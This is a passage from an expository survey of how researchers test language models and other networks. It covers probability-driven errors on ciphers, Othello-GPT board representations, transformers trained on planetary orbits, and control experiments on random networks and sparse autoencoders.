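The wrong answers were the kind the Bayesian argument predicts. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely lookalike, such as "own" to "owl", both models produced the ordinary word more often than the correct one. With a shift of ten, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy. When the input provides almost no information, the answer depends only on the prior probability of each output. The effect extends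 to numbers. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted a list of letters correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29.

Asking GPT-4 about its difficulties did not reveal them. After it gave fifteen wrong answers on three of these tasks, McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate how hard each question had been from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

### Reasoning models on the same tests

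OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to write out hidden reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on it. Its accuracy on ciphers was much higher than earlier models', but still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished. For example, o1 scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones.

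However, o1 used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter acronyms. Psychologists use reaction times in a similar way, to detect difficulty even when people make no mistakes. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", accuracy was again higher for alphabetical order than for reverse order.

The amount a model reasons is an imperfect measure of a problem's difficulty. Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tends to revisit versions of a problem it has already explored, and that beyond a certain point more reasoning can lower its accuracy. Still, the content of the reasoning can be revealing. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes R1 decoding a cipher correctly while repeatedly questioning the result because it "does not make sense in English". This is an anecdote,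 but the effect of the second term of Bayes' rule seems to be visible in the reasoning.

These models are old, and current ones would presumably get nearly everything right on the original tests. That would not contradict the hypothesis, because McCoy and colleagues said from the start that unlikely answers are harder for language models, not impossible. But this also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, since one can always respond to a perfect score by making the test harder. The clearest evidence against it would be a model that makes many mistakes on such tasks, but no more of them when the answer is unlikely.

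### From answers to representations

Rational analysis is one of several methods that Ku and colleagues recommend. Another, also at the computational level, is to check a model's judgements against the rules of rational thought. For any two events A and B, for instance,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

When researchers asked GPT-4 for the four probabilities separately, the total was systematically off zero, in a pattern similar to the one people show.

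Other methods are meant to reveal the algorithm a model uses. One tests for a mistake that people make. People who glimpse a red square and a blue circle sometimes report a red circle. Models that process images make the same kind of mistake, more often when the objects in a picture share more features. This suggests that they process the objects in parallel, using the same representations of colour and shape for all of them. Another method looks for associations that don't appear in a model's direct answers. GPT-4 answered cautiously when asked whether women are poor managers, but when asked to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often matched "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben.

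Similarity judgements show how much researchers can learn about a model from its answers alone. In work that Ku and colleagues describe, researchers asked a language model to rate how similar pairs of musical tones are. The ratings fell as the tones got further apart, but rose again at an octave. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which looks for an arrangement of points that puts similar items close together. The tones fit on a helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase, with each C directly above the C an octave below. A straight line would put a C closer to the B just below the next C than to that next C, but the model rated the two Cs as more similar. A circle would put both Cs at the same point, as if they were identical. Although the model had never heard a sound, its ratings produced a helix, as people's ratings do.

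This helix resembles the circle of weekdays in the activations of language models. But researchers could test that circle by intervening on it, whereas a helix calculated from ratings describes only the ratings. A model might produce those ratings because it has read that notes an octave apart sound alike, without having any helix in its activations.

### Symbols in the problem, a network in the mechanism

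Behaviour is also the main evidence in an older dispute about how the human mind works. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind must work by applying rules to symbols. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system of symbols and rules explains why, but the neural networks of the time did not guarantee that the two abilities would occur together. Defenders of the symbolic view also pointed out that people constantly produce new sentences and learn from very little data.

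In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reply that networks now do these things too, when judged by the standards researchers apply to people. Even with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks are weaker at learning from little data, since language models train on trillions of words and a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. But a network can acquire better inductive biases through meta-learning, in which it practises on many small learning problems. After such training, one network learned artificial languages from a handful of examples.

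Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities no longer show that the human mind uses symbols. They would keep symbols for describing the problem. Languages, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and both people and networks have to approximate them. The modular addition network is a good small example: its task is arithmetic, but it solves the task with waves. The cipher results fit as well. A program that applied the rule would handle a shift of two as easily as a shift of three, but GPT-4 came close to the rule only where it had probably seen many examples. (The fit isn't surprising, because Griffiths and McCoy worked on both papers.)

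Two kinds of evidence would count against this view. People might behave as a symbolic system would, and networks might not, on tests that are fair to both and unlike anything in the training data. Or interpretability researchers might find that networks produce this behaviour by implementing a symbolic system, which would make symbols part of the algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues mention findings that point this way, such as attention components that copy from earlier text largely regardless of content, but they also note that such circuits often break when the wording changes slightly.

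The view is weakest on how children learn. Networks have shown symbolic abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, often including a lot of code, and networks trained on as much input as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Because networks need so much more data than children do, their abilities are limited evidence about what a child's mind must contain.

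### Models as cultural technologies

Everyone mentioned so far in this section treats a model as comparable to an individual mind, even when they find differences. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) rejects the comparison. Gopnik is a psychologist who studies how children learn, and her co-authors Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans study politics, statistics and society. They think large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as systems that let people use what other people know.

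Their main analogy is the market price. A price compresses many facts about mines, factories and customers into one number, which people can act on without knowing those facts. It leaves out most of the detail, and sometimes something important, such as the harm done by carbon emissions. In their view, a language model compresses text in a similar way, so someone who asks it for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) wrote on his own site that such models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

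Farrell and colleagues argue that people and other animals, unlike large models, perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this one day, but deny that making large models larger will produce such a system. In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi repeated in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

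The results on probability don't help decide between the two views. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, which is nearly what McCoy and colleagues predicted. Success on new problems is a better test. According to Keller and Eisenmann, models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, on problems written for that year's contest. Farrell and colleagues could reply that they always allowed for models reorganising and transforming what people have written, not just summarising it. But the more they count as reorganising or transforming, the less their theory rules out. Their point about institutions seems sound either way, since a system could depend on other people's knowledge and still pursue goals, as people do.

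### Shortcuts, leaked tests and hidden abilities

A model or probe can score well on a test by using clues unrelated to the ability being tested. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes an example. The researchers trained probes to read from a model's activations how many times a given letter occurs in a word. In their first version, longer words tended to have higher counts, so a probe could do well just by detecting length. They made the lengths equal, but the word alone still predicted the answer 61% of the time. For instance, the letter itself gave a clue, because about half the questions with the answer "three" were about "e". After they removed these clues too, the probes did better than the word alone would allow in 14 of 16 models, compared with 2 of 16 in the first version. The flawed test had therefore failed to detect information that was there. The same clues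 would spoil a test that asked the model to count.

Another mundane explanation is that the test was in the model's training data. This concern arose with tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In the classic test, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave, sees the object moved, and must say where that person will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann recount that GPT-4 did as well as people on such tests in 2024, but the tests had been in print for decades and were probably in its training data. When a research assistant wrote forty new stories, GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old.

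Small changes to a familiar story provide a stricter test. In one standard version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Ullman concluded that these models probably have no theory of mind. Others replied in 2025 that many of the errors come from gaps in knowledge of the physical world. Many of them disappear when the story states that people can see through a transparent bag.

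That reply relies on an old distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. A system may fail because of how a question is worded, even if it has the ability. McCoy and colleagues found a clear case of this when they asked two models to compute (9/5)x + 32. Both did much better if the prompt began with a sentence saying only that the task was to give an answer based on an input, which adds no information. Their conclusions are fairly safe from this objection, because they compared two conditions under the same prompt. When they told the models to reason step by step, accuracy on ciphers rose, but a shift of two remained harder than a shift of one or three.

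The distinction can also become an excuse, since a defender can blame any failure on performance. It helps to say in advance which change to the test should reveal the ability, as the people who blamed the transparent bag in effect did.

McCoy and colleagues point out that a test designed for people will mostly catch the mistakes that people make, so it tends to make a model look human. They recommend describing the model in its own terms before comparing it with people. They also admit that they gave none of their tasks to people, who might well misread "owl" as "own" too.

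### Predicting people without working like them

A model that passes every check and answers just as people do could still work quite differently. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, discuss Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on participants' choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts the choices of new participants better than established psychological theories do. However, critics found that in some cases it predicts well even without being told the task, by picking up regularities in the sequence of choices, which no participant could have been doing. Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well with a false theory of how they move.

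Pavlick also co-wrote the paper on symbols, and the two arguments are consistent. If different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, human behaviour alone cannot prove that people use symbols. Behaviour can still rule out some mechanisms. For example, output scores can distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, see these limits as a reason to study models' internals. They compare the field to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists explained behaviour through stimulus and response, without reference to mental states. This failed to explain how people learn language, solve problems and hold things in working memory, and cognitive psychology replaced it in the 1960s. Davies and Khakzar think that most research on deep learning is still behaviourist, including methods that only identify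 which parts of an input affected the output. They think mechanistic interpretability could be the field's equivalent of the cognitive revolution. They divide it into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. They regard behavioural and mechanistic explanations as complementary.

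The comparison is useful, but it can give the wrong impression of behavioural experiments. Cognitive psychologists did not need to look inside the brain to replace behaviourism. In one well-known study, people took less time to confirm that a canary can sing than that a canary can fly. Psychologists explained this by a chain of stored associations in which singing is linked directly to canaries and flying is linked to birds, so confirming that a canary can fly takes an extra step. They kept the behaviourists' experiments but dropped their ban on internal explanations. Ku and colleagues also use behaviour to study what is internal, so "behaviourist" fits someone who only compares benchmark scores much better than it fits them.

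## Tests of whether a network represents the world behind its data

Researchers don't know what a language model ought to contain, so some train networks on data from a process they know completely, such as a board game or a simulated solar system. They can then check whether the network has a world model, an internal representation of that process, or only a long list of correlations in the data. Unlike the modular addition network, which received everything it needed as input, a network trained on lists of game moves never receives the board and has to infer it from the moves.

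### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs of their own colour. Any line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs flips to the player's colour. Every move must flip at least one disc.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, each with its own symbol. Nothing in the input showed that there was a board, that discs had colours or that C4 lay below B4. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with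 C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear form.

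To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's reading of one disc changed. They then let the computation continue and compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is especially hard to explain by correlations in the training games, which contained no such boards.

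Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT's encoding of the board was linear after all. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was correct for 99.6% of them, while one that classified them as black, white or empty was never correct for more than 75.0%.

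A little algebra shows why. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when

m × p = 1

A linear probe can add multiples of m and p but cannot multiply m by p, so it cannot recover the colour even if the network encodes both numbers perfectly. Identifying the empty squares, about 53% of the total, and guessing the rest at random would give roughly the same 75% accuracy.

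The right directions also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector at each layer to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", which cut the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc the same way cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Even 99% accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline that ignores flips, because one can guess much of the board from who played where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92% of the accuracy that tracking flips adds to this baseline, so Othello-GPT does keep track of them. A nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45%, but it was less accurate (89%) than the one Li and colleagues had trained. These figures imply that ignoring flips still gets about 80% of the squares right.

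The result holds for more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even when the transformer has only one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out each board position from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It cannot update the board after each move, as a person following the game does, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

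In 2024, researchers who studied the neurons of a network trained on Othello games found that it seems to track the board with many local rules. One neuron responds when the latest move is A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the record. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs other rules for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Hundreds of other neurons each detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it does not.

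This is consistent with the probe results. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes a network that updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves, but local rules can carry out both steps. This account is less accurate late in the game, when Nanda and colleagues found that the network often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than it correctly represents the whole board. They suggest that simpler clues are enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But when they altered the board representation in these positions, the predicted moves still changed as expected, with an average of 0.112 mistakes, so the network apparently uses both the board representation and the simpler clues.

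A world model could mean a representation of the world's current state or of the rules by which that state changes. Othello-GPT represents the state of the board very well. The rule for flipping discs is the same everywhere on the board, but the network seems to have learned it piecemeal. It is unclear whether a transformer of this size could apply one general rule to a whole game, so this may not be a failure of learning.

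### Planets without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a law in a network trained on planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler had described the planets' paths as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

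To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers gave it small new tasks and studied how it extrapolated. They call the method an inductive bias probe, although it does not examine the network's activations. In their simplest example, the lattice, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row, and the network trains on lists of steps (left, right or stay). The state is the walker's position. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3.

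The researchers make up a new task by assigning 0 or 1 to each position at random. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 examples of this task and record its answers for other lists of steps. They do this for 100 random tasks, starting from a fresh copy each time. If the network extrapolates by position, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" should get the same answer in every task, even when that answer is wrong. "Right, right" should often get a different one. Two scores measure this:

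respecting states = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that output 0 for every input would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any. The table gives some of their results, including those for LSTMs, an older type of network that processes its input one step at a time. The networks without pre-training started from random weights when learning the new tasks.

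| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pre-training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the lattice, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. On Othello, pre-training did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The pre-trained networks did worse than one would expect, given that they almost always chose legal moves.

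The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one. This fits how the networks were trained, since the loss at each step depends only on the next move. But the transformer's overall score was 0.62, so pairs of boards with the same legal moves must have been rare in the test and explain little of its poor result.

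The Othello scores come from larger transformers than Li's and cover only the first ten moves of a game. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The pre-trained transformer answered that question correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without pre-training. The researchers report that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe generally do better on such questions, but the transformer is an exception. Its training on games taught it something about the board that it could use for a new purpose.

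The evidence about orbits is more one-sided. There, the new tasks were simple functions of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and its predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, one of which was

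F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

A simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law all five times. The five formulas are not necessarily laws that the network follows, because this kind of search returns a formula for any set of predictions, however erratic. But they show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could infer the mass or the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses do not change along an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance.

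They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. The models were not told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. These models could presumably state Newton's law if asked, so the test measured whether they recognised where it applied.

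### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. Their co-author Surya Ganguli worked on deep linear networks with Saxe, and the paper is a good example of how learning theorists change the training conditions and look at what the network learns.

The first problem was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. In the finished network, the best linear direction for a coordinate matched its true value with an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a poor map of space can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces. In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues found that

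1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The network does not need to learn a map if it receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But then small errors build up as it predicts one position after another, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than those that used bins, whatever the amount of data.

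These two changes still did not produce Newton's law. The third was to limit how many past positions the network could use. When it could use 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. When it could use only two, the numbers reversed: about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. One can see why from a standard approximation for a moving body,

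r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the position, Δt the time between observations and a the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The network already has the two positions, so the acceleration is the only term it still has to work out.

The network that encoded ellipses made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A lower loss therefore does not mean that a network has learned the deeper law. Whether a network encoded forces or ellipses depended on a restriction the researchers imposed, which they chose because they already knew Newton's law.

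Liu and colleagues do not refute the earlier result. Their task was easier, with one planet and a sun whose gravitational strength was fixed, so the force depended only on distance. Their only evidence that the network represents forces comes from linear probes. Nobody has shown that their network would apply Newton's law when fine-tuned on new tasks, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

### Why the tests disagree

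Each kind of test uses a different sense of "has a world model":

| Test | What a positive result shows | Othello | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain the state in a form the probe can read | Positive for "mine" and "yours" | Forces or ellipses, depending on how many past positions the network can use |
| Intervention | The network uses the state for the task it was trained on | Positive | Not part of these studies |
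| Extrapolation | The network relies on the state when it learns new tasks | Mixed | Negative in Vafa's set-up |

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, as the experiments on tense showed. A network can also pass both probing and intervention tests and still fail to extrapolate. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe's error was lowest in the second-to-last layer, at 1.7%, and rose to 4.6% in the last layer, where the network has to produce a move. If fine-tuning is close to lazy and the features nearest the output concern legal moves, a short round of fine-tuning will probably use those features first. The network would then treat boards with the same legal moves as more alike than other boards. Vafa and colleagues found such a tendency, but nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not account for the confusion between boards with different legal moves.

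A probe might also fail on a network that extrapolates correctly, because the probe depends on how the network encodes the state. A researcher who relied on the linear probe for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no linear representation of the board. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it checks only whether two inputs lead to the same state, but it cannot find the representation or show how the network computes it.

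Extrapolation is probably the most useful test for predicting how a network will behave in new situations, and inductive bias matters in arguments about the goals of AI systems for the same reason. A negative result shows that the network did not rely on a representation of the state when it learned those tasks from those examples, but the network may still have one.

### Two philosophical verdicts

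Philosophers disagree about what such results mean. In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to use this information. Using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal part in the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

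Yetman argues that Othello-GPT meets all four. The linear probe's success shows that the information is present in a form the network could use, and the interventions show that it affects the choice of moves. The test without the C5 openings counts against the view that the network only looks up memorised answers. Yetman leaves open whether language models in general represent the world or only features of text.

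Othello-GPT's local rules do not count against this verdict, because they update a shared record of the board, which later parts of the network use to find legal moves. This makes them a crude way of drawing a map, unlike the rule followed by Yetman's driver, who can reach a school without a map by always turning right.

Vafa's results are a more serious difficulty. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, but Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. By that standard, a representation of the board should help with tasks other than predicting legal moves, and the evidence on this is mixed. Yetman accepts that robustness is always relative to a task and an environment. The case that Othello-GPT represents the board is very strong for predicting legal moves, but interventions on those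 moves cannot establish a more general claim.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more sceptical. Yetman's notion of representation concerns what an internal state does for the system, while Duede's concerns whether a network corresponds to its subject in the way a scientific model does. In a simple regression, each coefficient stands for something in the world. Some models of fluid flow instead move imaginary particles around a grid that corresponds to nothing in a real fluid, yet they predict large-scale patterns well. Duede argues that trained networks are more like these fluid models. Their inputs and outputs refer to the world, so the network as a whole represents its subject, but we have no good reason to assign meanings to its parts.

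Duede argues that networks spread information widely. If every weight is involved in every piece of content, "only the entire function" can represent anything. Retraining the network would also change what each unit contributes, so any meaning a unit had would be accidental.

Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the strong form of this claim, that the board exists only in the network as a whole. Nanda and colleagues could change one square in the model's representation of the board by adding one vector, and the moves the model predicted as legal changed accordingly. This should have been impossible if the strong claim were true. Yuan and Søgaard's finding that seven models learned similar features also makes these features look less accidental. Duede could correctly reply that a direction spread over many units is not a unit, but it is still a part of the network that researchers can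 find and change separately.

Duede is mainly concerned, though, with scientists who try to learn something new about the world from a network's internals, and the orbit experiments support the sceptical view. Vafa's network predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly, but nobody could have learned the law of gravity from it. Liu and colleagues found forces in one network and ellipses in another, but they admit that a researcher has to know what to look for before training a probe. The network with ellipses predicted better, so a scientist who didn't know Newton's laws and chose the more accurate network would not have found the forces.

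## Control experiments and the limits of internal evidence

Researchers who don't know what to look for can miss a law that a network has learned, but those who do know can find it even in networks that never learned it. The usual safeguard is a control experiment, in which they apply the same method to a system that cannot contain what they are looking for and check whether the method finds it anyway.

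### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. This happened because the analysis divided the brain into many small volumes and tested each one separately, without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone produces about 500 false positives.

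Méloux and colleagues repeated the demonstration on the language model BERT. They replaced its weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and found patterns in the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with.

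To look for such effects, they trained probes to read sentiment from each layer of the real BERT and from 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than chance, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the random copies. A random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, so a probe can still recover enough to detect a word like "awful". When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers of the real model beat the random copies.

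The result for geography was more positive. The researchers trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small open model. Probes on the initial word vectors already reached an R² of about 0.45. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the last layers, the difference was far too large to be chance. The model therefore builds up some information about where places are, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

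This control is cheap. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

so 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual threshold, since 1/21 is 0.048.

Other methods have the same problem as probes. Méloux and colleagues cite similar results for maps of which parts of an input mattered, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches. Denis Sutter and others proved in 2025 that even intervention-based methods, which match the steps of a proposed algorithm to a network's internal states, can fit an algorithm to a random network.

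Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. They would then report how uncertain the result is, much as a clinical trial reports a margin of error, and which other explanations do equally well. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but readers would be able to see the choice.

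### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

The best-known control of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on three random versions of each: the model before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and one that kept only the trained word vectors. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

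The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest model did relatively worse. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two model sizes they checked.

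The features were different, however. One feature of an untrained model fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches or running shoes. Another, from a model with random weights, fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Such features score well because they are very easy to explain. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, and some of these still had accurate explanations. Random models had hardly any features that responded to varied tokens and could also be explained accurately.

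Several people made this point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter noted that Anthropic had tried a random one-layer model in 2023 and had been unable to make sense of most features that were not about single tokens. Another commenter, who was not surprised by the result, thought that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. A little algebra supports this. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few features from a long list, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds the strengths. A random layer that multiplies x by W gives

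Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths have not, so an autoencoder can recover features of the text from a network that has learned nothing.

The study by Heap and colleagues shows that a high average score for explanations is weak evidence about what a model learned. It does not show that autoencoders are useless, as the replies point out, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that. Tests that depend on the model's own performance, such as the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues, are safer because a random network makes no good predictions that the test could damage.

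Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 for editing specific facts, compared with 0.72. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This restriction is looser than it seems, because the direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The other versions were competitive too, and this objection doesn't apply to them because they fixed either the directions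 or the patterns of activation completely.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. One popular type of autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the features, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the better type found 43% of the features and the other types found 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

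### Features that change from run to run

If sparse autoencoders found a model's own units, two of them trained on the same model should learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting weights. They shared only 30% of their features.

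In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared across runs. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of unstable features were also more often about fragments of words.

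Different runs found different directions, but these directions filled roughly the same region of activation space, so the unstable features are not just noise. Similarly, north-east and north-west work as well as north and east for describing positions on a map. A claim about the region can hold across different starting weights even when a claim about an individual feature does not.

### A network with two neurons

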